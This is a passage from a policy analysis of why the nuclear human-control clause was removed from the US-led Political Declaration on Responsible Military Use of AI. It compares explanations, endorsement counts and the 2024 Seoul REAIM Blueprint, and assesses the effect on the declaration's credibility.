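| Be able to switch it off | Yes, by design | Yes, or use another appropriate safeguard |
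| Let its own experts examine the methods and data | Yes, they should be auditable | Yes, they should be transparent and auditable |
| Apply human judgment when using it | Yes, at "appropriate levels" | Not mentioned |
| Keep people in control of every critical step in informing and executing a nuclear decision | Yes | Not mentioned |

The November text is slightly better on the quality of the tool and its operators, but it gives the state less guidance on how to connect the tool to the people who give orders.

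The most cautious arrangement would send the tool's output to a warning crew, who would check it against data from other sensors and could reject it before anything reaches the leader. Assuming proper testing and training, this arrangement complies with both texts.

A faster arrangement would send the classification and the recommendation straight to the leader's screen. A person would still make the nuclear decision, so the government could truthfully say it had a human in the loop. It could defend the arrangement under the November text by pointing to its tests, its trained staff and the officials who approved the tool. The nuclear clause would have made the arrangement hard to defend, because classifying an apparent attack is critical to informing the decision and no person would have controlled that step. The general phrase about human judgment would have been a much weaker obstacle,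 because the government could have called the leader's own judgment an appropriate level.

The most dangerous arrangement would be a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically on a high-confidence warning. The nuclear clause would have explicitly ruled this out. Under the November text, critics would have to rely on the preamble's human chain of command, the "appropriate care" in measure E or the legal reviews in measure B. These arguments are reasonable, and most governments would surely accept them. But a state that wanted such a system could reply that a human commander had approved it and switched it on, and no measure explicitly requires more.

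Only the nuclear clause set a minimum for human involvement, requiring people to control each critical step however well the machine performed. States can meet all the November measures by improving the machine, training its users or supervising its introduction.

Neither version of the Declaration would have made the leader's part in the decision meaningful. European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* sets out minimum requirements for human control when AI produces the assessment. Decision-makers must know that it came from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Measure G helps at least the leader's staff challenge the assessment, and the nuclear clause would have protected the leader's authority to disregard it. Neither version provides for the time. The February text did not carry over the three-power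 working paper's separate promise on time for leaders. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer in the 1983 false alarm, told the BBC in an interview quoted by the Washington Examiner that there was "no rule" about how long he could think before reporting a strike. He knew that the alarm was false only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

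## Why the clause was removed

The United States published no explanation with the November text. In its release for the launch on 13 November 2023, the State Department praised the "ten concrete measures" without mentioning that there had been twelve statements before. Steene and Jenks published a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary the same day that also did not mention the missing clause, although Steene had helped develop the Declaration.

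Only two explanations are on record. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave one at the launch. Michael Depp, then a research associate at the Washington think tank CNAS, gave the other four months later. Remarks by Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office probably drafted the text, suggest a third possible reason, but he never said it was why the clause was removed.

### The official explanation

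According to SIPRI, which cites Jenkins's speech at the launch, US consultations with allies had suggested that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". Jenkins was well placed to know, since her department ran the diplomacy. But the phrase describes only how the consultations ended, not who wanted more discussion or what the disagreement was. A diplomat might have said the same whether the allies found the wording confusing or rejected it on principle.

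The explanation does fit what US officials had said they wanted from the February text. *State Department response to Breaking Defense* (2023), a set of written answers to a defence news site, describes the text as a foundation for dialogue and expresses the hope of building an international consensus. It adds that the United States had committed itself to all of the practices in the text. The United States could therefore give up one of the twelve statements in negotiations without changing its own conduct.

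In September, Jenkins was still urging countries without nuclear weapons to adopt the clause. She argued in VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena* that each new supporter would help make it a real norm. Harris announced the first 31 endorsements about six weeks later. The United States probably gave up the clause in those weeks, unless Jenkins was publicly defending it while her own negotiators were already offering to drop it. In either case, the pressure to remove it probably came from outside her office.

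Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that each country has its own understanding of "human control". One government may take it to mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop. Countries also disagree on what NC3 includes. In China the term refers mainly to command-and-control software and applications, a much narrower meaning than the American one. Two years after the deletion, states had still not defined which specific actions must stay under human oversight.

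Human control over "informing" a decision also can't mean the same thing between India and Pakistan as it does between the United States and Russia, where missiles usually have much further to fly. When India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to its prime minister.

Several nuclear-armed governments later adopted narrower wording. The Arms Control Association quotes a joint US-Chinese affirmation of 2024 about "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and an Indian statement of February 2026 about "decisions regarding nuclear weapons". Neither explicitly mentions the warning and intelligence that come before a decision. Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into any international agreement, arguing that international law does not clearly define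 them. None of these governments was among the allies the United States consulted in 2023, but their choices suggest that the breadth of the clause was a real difficulty.

American officials had needed persuading too. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 conversation with two former officials, Chris McGuire recalls proposing at the White House in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Colleagues from the Pentagon found this "weird" and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. In his telling, the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because the Pentagon had more pressing concerns. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, remembers nuclear specialists asking why they had to deal with AI on top of their other problems. Neither man explains the deletion, but if officials in Washington reacted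 this way, foreign ministries considering the question for the first time in 2023 plausibly wanted more time.

Still, uncertainty about the wording cannot be the whole explanation. The same governments accepted "high-consequence applications" and "appropriate safeguards" in the November text, although the Declaration defines neither. They were evidently willing to leave important terms undefined for military AI in general. Something about nuclear weapons made them less willing, but it is not clear from Jenkins's three words what that was.

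The discussion she called for does not seem to have followed among the endorsing states either. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary who led the State Department's arms control bureau, described their work in an April 2024 interview with Arms Control Today, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. The states had formed three working groups. The United States and Bahrain chaired one on assurance, or how to establish that AI systems are reliable, Canada and Portugal chaired one on accountability, and Austria chaired the third. Stewart did not mention any plan to take up nuclear weapons. Her interviewers asked at length about nuclear arms control and the Declaration, but not about the dropped nuclear clause.

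Stewart expressed a general caution that resembles Jenkins's explanation. Asked about a binding treaty on military AI, she replied that governments would first have to agree on a standard definition of AI, which they lacked. But she presented the Declaration as the place for building a common understanding. By that reasoning, a subject that governments did not yet understand well was a good candidate for the Declaration, which is non-binding and commits its supporters to further talks.

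By the spring of 2024, US officials were treating the two subjects separately. At a U.S. State Department (2024) briefing in May, Paul Dean, an official from Stewart's bureau, finished discussing the Declaration before turning to nuclear stability as a different question. Su and colleagues cite an online roundtable on AI and nuclear weapons in June 2024 for experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states. But in March 2025, SIPRI found there had still been no discussion of a governance framework designed specifically for AI in nuclear forces.

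### The objection that the clause legitimised nuclear weapons

Depp gave a more specific reason in March 2024, writing that the clause was missing because many signatories were reluctant "to legitimize, in their view, nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them". Later in the same article he attributed the hesitancy to "many nonnuclear states". Depp, an outside analyst, named no government and cited no source. He may have heard this from officials or inferred it from the positions such states usually take.

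The reasoning he attributed to them has three steps:

1. A government that endorses a rule on how states should decide to use nuclear weapons implies that using them can be acceptable.
2. A government that rejects nuclear weapons should not imply this.
3. Such a government should therefore not endorse the rule.

Few people would dispute the second step, because a party to the TPNW would undermine its own position by suggesting that other states may use nuclear weapons. The argument therefore depends on the first step.

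The first step is logically wrong, because a government can limit a danger without approving of it. The law of armed conflict requires armies to treat prisoners humanely, and a government that accepts this rule does not have to approve of the war in which the prisoners were taken. Similarly, a government can believe that any nuclear strike would be a crime and still think it especially dangerous to let a machine start one, since a fault could cause a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Jenkins's appeal to countries without nuclear weapons makes sense only if this distinction holds.

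The objectors could answer that what matters in diplomacy is the conclusion other governments will draw from a signature, not what the text strictly implies. The clause appeared among "best practices" in a declaration on *responsible* military use, so a reader might well have concluded that a nuclear strike under human control counts as responsible. The phrase "sovereign decisions" strengthened that impression. A sentence such as "No state should allow a machine to launch nuclear weapons" would have kept the core of the clause while suggesting much less approval.

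The clause also fit poorly with the first statement in the February text, on using military AI lawfully. A government that considers any nuclear strike unlawful would have been endorsing both respect for the law and a procedure for ordering such a strike. The two statements do not contradict each other, but a foreign minister would have found them awkward to explain to a parliament opposed to nuclear weapons.

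A disclaimer like the one that Austria and 16 other states attached to their own proposals in 2022 would have dealt with most of this. But some objectors may have had a deeper worry that no disclaimer could remove. If nuclear-armed governments can point to a widely endorsed list of good practices, they can present their arsenals as well managed, which may weaken the pressure on them to disarm. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already put "responsible practices" in the title of their 2022 working paper. Endorsements from many states would have helped them make that case, whatever disclaimers those states added.

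This is a reasonable concern, but the likely harm seems small. Almost every government already belongs to the NPT, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and membership has not stopped anyone from demanding disarmament. The clause addressed the danger that automation could make an accidental nuclear war more likely, and such a war would also harm countries without nuclear weapons. The objectors' best reply is that the clause would have done little to reduce that danger, since three nuclear powers had already made the promise and an endorsement from a country such as San Marino was unlikely to change Russian policy. That reply has some merit, although Jenkins was counting on the combined effect of many endorsements. Overall, the objection was a good reason to reword the clause, but it only weakly supported dropping the subject.

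Governments without nuclear weapons have not generally avoided discussing how nuclear-armed states run their forces. Su and colleagues credit them with a key role in raising concerns about new technologies and pressing for strong measures to reduce nuclear risk. In April 2025, for example, the Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament, a group of non-nuclear states that includes Argentina, submitted a working paper on the impact of emerging technologies ahead of the 2026 NPT conference. Its concerns included anti-satellite weapons, which could threaten NC3. States that reject nuclear weapons may still have disliked the February wording.

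No TPNW party is known to have said publicly that it opposed the clause because it would legitimise nuclear weapons. Depp's word "many" is also hard to reconcile with the list of endorsing states. Of the 45 that joined the United States at the launch, 28 were members of NATO, an alliance that relies on nuclear deterrence. Australia, Japan and South Korea also rely on American nuclear protection. Only a few of the others, including Austria, Ireland, Malta and San Marino, belonged to the TPNW. Depp may have been counting NATO governments that face strong anti-nuclear opinion at home, or he may have exaggerated.

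However, a few objectors could have been enough if the United States particularly wanted their support. Austria is the obvious candidate, because it was among the most committed opponents of nuclear weapons and its endorsement helped answer the campaigners who saw the Declaration as a way to block a treaty on autonomous weapons. US negotiators would have had good reason to drop a sentence to win Austria's support, although there is no direct evidence that Austria asked them to.

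### Whether the clause addressed the wrong states

Horowitz discussed the Declaration and nuclear weapons separately in his January 2024 CSIS interview. When the interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked what countries were agreeing to by signing the Declaration, Horowitz mentioned international humanitarian law, testing and other forms of good governance. When Allen later asked about AI in nuclear command and control, Horowitz cited the Nuclear Posture Review and called human involvement a commitment "that we would invite all nuclear-armed states to make". He also mentioned the 2022 statement with France and the United Kingdom, and said the United States had invited other countries to do the same. Allen didn't ask why the nuclear clause had been removed.

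One could infer from these answers that the United States had come to see the Declaration as the wrong place for the clause. A promise about nuclear decisions is most useful when it comes from the nine governments that can make those decisions. After the deletion, outside experts recommended seeking a commitment from the nuclear powers themselves. Kahn called for a separate commitment, which she thought "could be an easy win" because three of them already accepted the principle. Depp suggested pursuing it in the regular meetings of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, and approaching India, Pakistan and Israel as well. But both were proposing what to do next. Kahn gave no reason for the deletion, and Depp blamed the reluctance of other states.

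This explanation is seriously weak as an account of the motive, because only four months before Horowitz's interview, Jenkins had argued that the norm needed support from countries without nuclear weapons. US officials may have changed their minds, but nothing on record shows that they did. Horowitz was more likely describing where the pledge could go after it was dropped from the Declaration, since an official who had to defend the shorter text had good reason to point to other venues. Dean's May 2024 appeal for China and Russia to make a similar statement, reported by Fox News, was probably also about the pledge's future rather than the reason for its removal.

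The other venues may still have made the clause easier to give up. Vaddi says the United States worked for "a couple of years" to obtain its November 2024 joint statement with China. If so, American diplomats were probably pursuing the pledge with China while others were consulting allies about the Declaration. Vaddi's dates are not fully reliable. He says Britain and France adopted the pledge after the Nuclear Posture Review, but their joint paper with the United States came out three months before it. His general account is still plausible. Officials who expected to get the promise from China directly would have seen less need to insist on it in a document that China was unlikely to endorse.

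### Whether Washington wanted to escape the commitment

A more suspicious reading is that the United States dropped the clause to leave itself free to automate its own nuclear forces. Some of McGuire's comments could encourage this reading. He thinks AI has to be used throughout NC3 and calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. The clause made no exception for later decisions, but he expects that once a nuclear war has begun, AI may be making many decisions, potentially including some about further nuclear use.

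The evidence is strongly against the reading that the United States removed the clause to escape the commitment. Removing it from the Declaration did not release the United States from the commitment, which remained in the Nuclear Posture Review and the three-power working paper. Horowitz reaffirmed it within two months of the Declaration's launch. According to the Arms Control Association, Congress then wrote into the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, and the Trump administration repeated the human-in-the-loop pledge in May 2026.

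### How the explanations fit together

Each explanation leads to different expectations about who objected and what the United States and its partners would do next.

| Explanation | Who gives it | Who would have objected | What should have followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject needed more discussion | Jenkins, as cited by SIPRI | Allies unsure what the clause required, especially those with a role in nuclear missions or early warning | Talks among the endorsing states on AI and nuclear weapons |
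| Endorsing the clause would legitimise nuclear weapons | Depp | TPNW parties and other critics of nuclear weapons | The same states resisting similar wording elsewhere |
| The clause addressed the wrong states | Nobody directly; an inference from Horowitz's remarks | Possibly no one | The United States taking the pledge to nuclear-armed states |

Jenkins's and Depp's accounts are easy to reconcile. "Much more discussion" is a polite way to describe a dispute about legitimacy, and most American allies are also "nonnuclear states". The idea that the clause addressed the wrong states conflicts with their accounts only if the United States acted entirely on its own initiative, which SIPRI's account of the consultations makes unlikely.

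The most plausible explanation is that several governments objected for different reasons. Austria may have disliked the implied acceptance of nuclear weapons, while a NATO member that hosts American bombs may have worried about what "executing" required of its pilots. Rewording the clause to satisfy both would have been difficult, because a critic of nuclear weapons would have wanted a disclaimer about their legitimacy, which governments that depend on nuclear deterrence might have resisted. US officials also wanted a good number of endorsements for Harris to announce in London. Deleting the clause was the quickest solution, and the three nuclear powers that had already made the promise gave up very little.

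Much of this is guesswork, because no negotiating record, intermediate draft or list of objectors has come to light. It is unclear how many governments objected, whether the United States first offered a narrower version, or whether any state made the deletion a condition of its support. The last question matters most, because if the reluctant governments would have endorsed the Declaration anyway, the United States gained nothing by removing the clause. The best indirect evidence comes from the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, where more than 60 countries endorsed a document that contained the clause's wording.

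## What the omission did to the number and kind of endorsing states

As late as 30 October 2023, the United States had announced no partners for a declaration that included the nuclear clause. Two weeks later it had 45 partners for a version without the clause, and by the end of 2024 it had close to 60. Dropping the clause may not explain the increase, because several other things changed in those months, and in September 2024 a document with nearly the same nuclear wording attracted slightly more states than the Declaration ever did.

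### The count

Published totals differ mainly because some include the United States and others don't. Harris announced 31 foreign governments on 1 November, while Steene and Jenks count 32 states. On 13 November the U.S. State Department named 45 governments besides its own, or 46 in all. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* makes clear that Harris's 31 are part of the 45. But Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reports that 45 countries joined "on Monday", so a reader might have added the two figures together.

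Governments also kept signing between announcements. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the initial number as 47, one more than the launch list, presumably from a slightly later count. In January 2024 Gregory Allen told Horowitz that he had last counted 47 other countries, and Horowitz replied that the total was now 51, including the United States. By March it was 54, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the endorsing states' first meeting. Sixty countries attended that meeting, so at least six of them had not endorsed the text.

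| Date | States, including the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | No foreign endorsers announced | *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* |
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | U.S. State Department |
| 9 January 2024 | 51 | Horowitz, at CSIS |
| 19–20 March 2024 | 54 | Akin Gump |
| 27 November 2024 | 58 | SIPRI |

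The last two figures probably include the United States, as Horowitz's did, but this is not clear from the sources. The highest published total is still 58. The endorsing states stopped meeting in 2025, so nobody has had much reason to update it.

### Who joined

Of the 45 governments at the launch, 36 were in Europe, counting Türkiye, Cyprus, Armenia and Georgia. The other nine were Canada, four African states (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco) and four from Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea). No government from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia had joined.

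Of the 45 endorsing states, 31 were NATO members or other close military allies of the United States. Horowitz was proud that the list went beyond "the usual suspects", but it did not go far beyond them. Norway and Poland were the only NATO members missing. Poland had co-sponsored the American draft articles on autonomous weapons in Geneva that May, so it probably did not object to the general approach.

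The list became more varied during 2024. The Dominican Republic and Bahrain had joined by the spring. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024), which draws on archived copies of the State Department's web page, lists Ukraine, Panama, Ethiopia, Israel and New Zealand among the states that joined later. In March 2024, Depp thought the United States still had a long way to go in winning support in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. He argued that signing up governments that already agreed with the text would do little to change behaviour.

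Five governments at the launch were parties to the TPNW: Austria, Ireland, Malawi, Malta and San Marino. Four of these are European, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* counts only five parties in Europe. The fifth, the Holy See, was not at the launch.

The Declaration did much worse with TPNW parties outside Europe, where most of them are. Malawi was the only one of these on the launch list. The Dominican Republic, New Zealand and Panama joined later, bringing the known total of TPNW parties, including those in Europe, to eight. A United Nations (2023) report lists 59 parties at the treaty's meeting that year. Chile, Kazakhstan, Mexico and South Africa attended that meeting, but none was on the Declaration's launch list. Deleting the clause wasn't enough to win over most of the governments that reject nuclear weapons.

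The Philippines, for example, belongs to the TPNW and is an American ally. Depp considered it a priority because the United States might want to base autonomous systems there. The Philippines had still not signed in March 2024, four months after the United States dropped the clause.

Among the nuclear-armed states, France, the United Kingdom and the United States backed the Declaration from the start, and Israel joined between March and October 2024. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea did not join, and there is no sign that any of them has endorsed it since. Israel was therefore the only nuclear-armed state to join after the clause was removed that had not already promised to keep humans in control.

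China's absence attracted the most attention. Analysts told Wang that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limits on its military options. If they were right, the nuclear clause was not the main obstacle, because the ten remaining measures also set some limits.

### Other reasons for the growth in 2023

The absence of endorsers before November is a poor baseline for judging the omission's effect. The United States presented the February text as a starting point for talks, and it is unclear how many governments it had formally asked to sign before the autumn. Even a friendly government has to consult its foreign and defence ministries and their lawyers before it endorses a text about its own armed forces. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes a State Department official who in August was already describing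 the Declaration as a "launch pad" for dialogue among endorsing states. The public version still included the clause then, and the department evidently expected to find supporters.

Most of the early endorsers also had little to object to in the rest of the text. In 2021, NATO had adopted principles for military AI that were substantially similar to the Pentagon's. For the 28 NATO members on the launch list, much of the Declaration therefore restated what their alliance had already agreed. They would probably have accepted those parts whenever the United States asked.

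Removing the nuclear clause was also only one of many changes to the text. Depp attributes most of the edits to haggling over individual words. A government that sells weapons or guards its software closely may have cared more about the edits on exports and audits than about nuclear command. Because all the edits appeared together, it is impossible to tell from the number of endorsements which ones affected states' decisions.

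Vice President Harris's trip to London for the UK's AI safety summit also gave American diplomats a deadline and other governments a chance to have their support noticed. Some states that would have signed eventually may have signed by 1 November because she was about to announce how many states had endorsed the declaration.

Ordinary diplomacy could add many states without further concessions, assuming that the 31 governments Harris cited in her speech had already agreed to the final wording. Another 26 foreign governments later endorsed the same ten measures, fourteen in the twelve days after the speech and twelve over the following year. The deletion could still have helped, because some of these later governments might have refused a text with the clause. But if diplomacy could nearly double the total after the deletion, it could also have produced some of the earlier growth that accompanied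 the change.

The objection Depp described, that endorsing the clause would legitimise nuclear weapons, is most natural for TPNW parties. At least eight of them endorsed the Declaration. Seven of the states that joined after the launch are known by name, which leaves five or six of the 58 endorsing states unidentified. If all of those were TPNW parties too, and every TPNW party would have rejected the February text, the United States would have lost 13 or 14 endorsements, leaving about 44. That is a rough upper limit on the effect of this objection.

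The real loss would probably have been smaller, since some TPNW parties may not have felt strongly about the clause. But this upper limit leaves out governments outside the treaty that disliked the clause for other reasons, such as allies unsure what it would require of their own forces. The best evidence on those governments comes from Seoul.

### The Seoul Blueprint

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, which produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", printed in full in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024). Sixty-one states supported it, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Japan Times (2024) reported that 60 of the 96 participating countries supported it, including the United States and most of its allies. It also listed Russia among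 the participants that refused, but Russia had not been invited, according to the AFP report in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

The fifth paragraph of the Blueprint contains the core of the dropped clause word for word, from "human control and involvement" to "nuclear weapons employment". The drafters changed what surrounds it:

- They described human control as "especially crucial" instead of writing that "States should" maintain it. Nobody in particular has to do anything.
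- They put the sentence in a paragraph about stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, after a statement that AI should support disarmament.
- They added that it was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

The last addition answers much of the objection Depp described. A government that rejects nuclear weapons could support the sentence and point to the disclaimer if anyone accused it of accepting them.

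The Blueprint also calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. This resembles the phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the United States had cut from the Declaration, along with the nuclear clause, ten months earlier. So the states in Seoul backed a document with versions of both deleted references to human control.

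SIPRI identifies the four nuclear-armed states that backed the Blueprint, so a comparison of the two documents can cover all nine. Among the Blueprint's other backers, *Dr Ng* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, confirms Singapore's support, and Kenyan Foreign Policy's *Kenya Backs ‘Blueprint’ for AI Use in Military* (2024) confirms Kenya's. Kenya is not on the Declaration's launch list or among its known later endorsers.

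| Endorsed | Nuclear-armed states | Other states | TPNW parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | France, United Kingdom, United States | Singapore, South Korea | None confirmed |
| Declaration only | Israel | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Blueprint only | Pakistan | Kenya | None confirmed |
| Neither | China, India, North Korea, Russia | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Declaration, with position on the Blueprint unconfirmed | None | Bahrain, Ukraine and others | Austria, Dominican Republic, Ireland, Malawi, Malta, New Zealand, Panama, San Marino |

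The TPNW parties matter most for testing Depp's explanation, but their positions on the Blueprint are the hardest to determine. If Austria, Ireland and New Zealand also endorsed the Blueprint, they were able to accept the nuclear wording once it came with a disclaimer. If they endorsed the Declaration but refused the Blueprint, his explanation would look much stronger. Press reports from Seoul name only a few supporters, and none of the eight TPNW parties is among them. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Austria, Ireland, Malta and Panama as endorsers of the 2026 REAIM document. These four therefore don't avoid the summits on principle, but their 2026 endorsement doesn't establish whether they endorsed the Blueprint in 2024.

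NATO had 32 members by September 2024. Even if all of them backed the Blueprint, along with Australia, Japan and South Korea, at least 26 of its 61 supporters came from elsewhere. Many states in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific are parties to the TPNW, so at least one of those 26 probably was too.

### What individual states' choices suggest

Israel is the best evidence for the view that dropping the clause widened the Declaration's appeal. It endorsed the document without nuclear wording and refused the one with it. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it had an obvious reason to avoid a text about how states should control them.

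However, Israel also did not endorse the REAIM call to action of February 2023, which had no rule on nuclear decisions. Its choices could equally reflect a preference for documents written by the United States, its closest ally. Israel also did not join the Declaration until at least March 2024, months after the clause was dropped.

Pakistan, by contrast, supported the nuclear wording in Seoul but never endorsed the Declaration. The November 2023 text did not mention Pakistan's arsenal, so the nuclear wording did not keep Pakistan out, at least after that date. Pakistan had proposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in March 2023, and it may have had little interest in an American document that campaigners saw as a substitute for one.

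China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint does not show that it objected to the nuclear sentence. Fortune's headline suggests that it did, by describing the Blueprint as an agreement to "ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons", but the article gives no reason for China's decision, and the Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Blueprint covered much more than nuclear weapons. Two months later, President Xi Jinping joined President Biden in affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China might still have disliked the Blueprint's broader wording about "informing" the decision, but it had also declined to endorse the Declaration, which had no nuclear wording.

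Comparing the two REAIM summits partly avoids the problem of comparing an American document with an international one. The 2023 call to action had 57 government supporters, and the later Blueprint had 61. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that China backed the first document but not the second. REAIM thus lost the support of one nuclear-armed power, but overall support did not fall when the Blueprint added a sentence on nuclear weapons.

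### How far the comparison can go

The number of states that endorsed the Seoul document shows that a text with nuclear wording could win broad support in September 2024. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened in November 2023 if the clause had stayed in. By the Seoul summit, governments had known about the clause for a year and a half, and American officials had publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment. A foreign ministry that hesitated over the clause in October 2023 because it was unfamiliar could have been comfortable with it a year later.

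The Seoul REAIM summit also made the Blueprint easier to endorse. The Declaration was an American text that other governments could join, while South Korea organised the summit with Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya as co-hosts. SIPRI describes REAIM as a more inclusive platform. This made endorsement easier for governments that did not want to be seen following the United States. More than 90 states sent representatives, and their ministers were already there when the hosts presented the document.

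Endorsing the Blueprint also committed governments to less than endorsing the Declaration, which requires a promise to carry out its measures. The Blueprint's supporters mostly "recognize", "stress" or "affirm" things, though they also make some commitments to further discussion and cooperation. The nuclear sentence is similarly mild, and it has the disclaimer about disarmament.

All these differences would tend to raise the number of supporters in Seoul, so they could hide a loss of support caused by the nuclear wording. Perhaps the Blueprint would have attracted 70 states without it. The totals are similar, 61 and 58, but the two lists of signatories differ, as Israel, Pakistan and Kenya show. Nobody ran a fair test, which would have required offering two versions of one text to the same governments at the same time.

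Even so, the evidence points against a large effect. Most American allies, who made up two-thirds of the Declaration's launch list, accepted the nuclear wording in Seoul. Most TPNW parties stayed out of the Declaration even after the clause was dropped. The deletion could therefore have changed the decisions of only a fairly small group of governments. It probably gained the United States a handful of endorsements, perhaps including Austria's, and it may have persuaded some allies to sign sooner. A disclaimer like the one in the Blueprint might have won over many of the same governments, but American diplomats would have had to negotiate it before Harris spoke in London.

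## Whether the omission cost the declaration credibility

Dropping the nuclear clause probably gained the United States a handful of endorsements but lost it some credibility. The deletion had almost no effect on the American promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. It did more damage to the claim that the Declaration covered the gravest risks of military AI, because the text no longer mentioned the military use of AI that could do the most harm. It also made it a little awkward for the United States to ask China and Russia to promise human control too, although China later made a promise of its own. These effects mattered less after January 2025, when a new US administration stopped working on the Declaration.

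### The American promise

Depp regretted the deletion but did not expect it to affect US policy much, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained the promise. However, a posture review states the policy of the administration that wrote it, so a promise that rests on one can lapse without an announcement. The second Trump administration decided not to produce a review, and in an October 2025 RSIS commentary, Mennesson and Harjani could not tell how far even the 2018 review, from Trump's first term, still applied.

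The US commitment to keep a human in the loop did not lapse. Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026) reports that General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, repeated the Nuclear Posture Review's sentence on it almost word for word in testimony in March 2025. He was explaining how his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", so he evidently saw no conflict between that use and the commitment. In May 2026 the administration reported to the NPT review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

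Congress had meanwhile put a related principle into law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) quotes section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, under which AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The three safeguards listed are the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's decisions.

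The statute is more durable than the nuclear clause, since a president cannot discard it by skipping a posture review. But it is also narrower, because its three safeguards concern weapons and orders and do not clearly cover the warning and intelligence a president receives before deciding. The American commitment for that stage still depends on statements by the executive branch.

A harsher critic could object that dropping the promise of human control lost little, because it doesn't tell engineers which AI systems to build for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Federation's report summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, who knew of no agreed US guidance on where AI may be used in NC3 and no metrics for judging a proposal. They worried least about AI used for logistics and maintenance, or whose outputs people have time to check, and more about AI that supports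 rapid decisions when nobody can check its work.

The Declaration might have helped with this. Unlike the three-power working paper, it included plans for regular meetings and working groups to put its principles into practice. If the clause had stayed, officials from three nuclear powers and dozens of other countries would have had a reason to discuss what human control requires in, say, a missile-warning centre. Losing that opportunity probably harmed the promise most, although the meetings would not have lasted long.

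### A list of good practices without the gravest case

Depp called the integration of autonomy into nuclear command and control "among the most consequential uses of AI". He also thought that the clause would have made it harder for endorsing states to do anything needlessly dangerous. That second claim is too strong, because the clause would have restrained few governments able to start a nuclear war. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were the only nuclear-armed states to endorse the Declaration at its launch, and all three had already made the same promise. Israel joined later, but it might have stayed away if the clause had remained.

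Depp's first point is more persuasive. The United States presented the Declaration as guidance for the full range of military AI. The November measures apply to nuclear forces, but readers have to infer this from general phrases such as "high-consequence applications". A government that wanted to show it took the worst risks seriously would normally mention the worst one explicitly.

Deleting the clause may also have done more harm than never including it would have. The November text does not authorize automating nuclear forces, but a government that wanted to automate part of its own could cite the removal of the earlier draft's human control requirement as evidence that governments had failed to agree on such a rule. The United States could have forestalled this argument with one sentence in its press release saying that endorsing states had left nuclear weapons to other forums. No government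 is known to have used the argument, so this harm remains hypothetical.

Critics doubted the Declaration even when it contained the clause. On launch day, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association warned that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity". Gizmodo called the text "vague" and "toothless" in the same article that described the nuclear provision as "maybe most notable". Keeping the clause would not have satisfied either critic. The clause would have been one of the hardest commitments to check, because governments keep their nuclear command systems secret and outsiders cannot see whether a person or a program filtered the radar data.

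Klare, though, complained that nobody could punish a state for breaking a principle, while Depp complained that an important principle was missing. A principle can still be useful without enforcement. A member of parliament can ask a defence minister whether new warning software is consistent with a text the government has endorsed, and the minister has to answer or look evasive. In Britain or France, the questioner could still cite the 2022 working paper. In Canada or Japan, which were not parties to that paper, the Declaration would have been the obvious text to cite, but it has been of little use for this since November 2023.

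Dropping the nuclear clause made the Declaration less complete but hardly less enforceable, since its principles were non-binding. Although readers who already considered such principles worthless had no reason to think less of it, the omission was most disappointing for those who believed the principles could influence governments, including many of the Declaration's supporters.

### Asking China and Russia for the same promise

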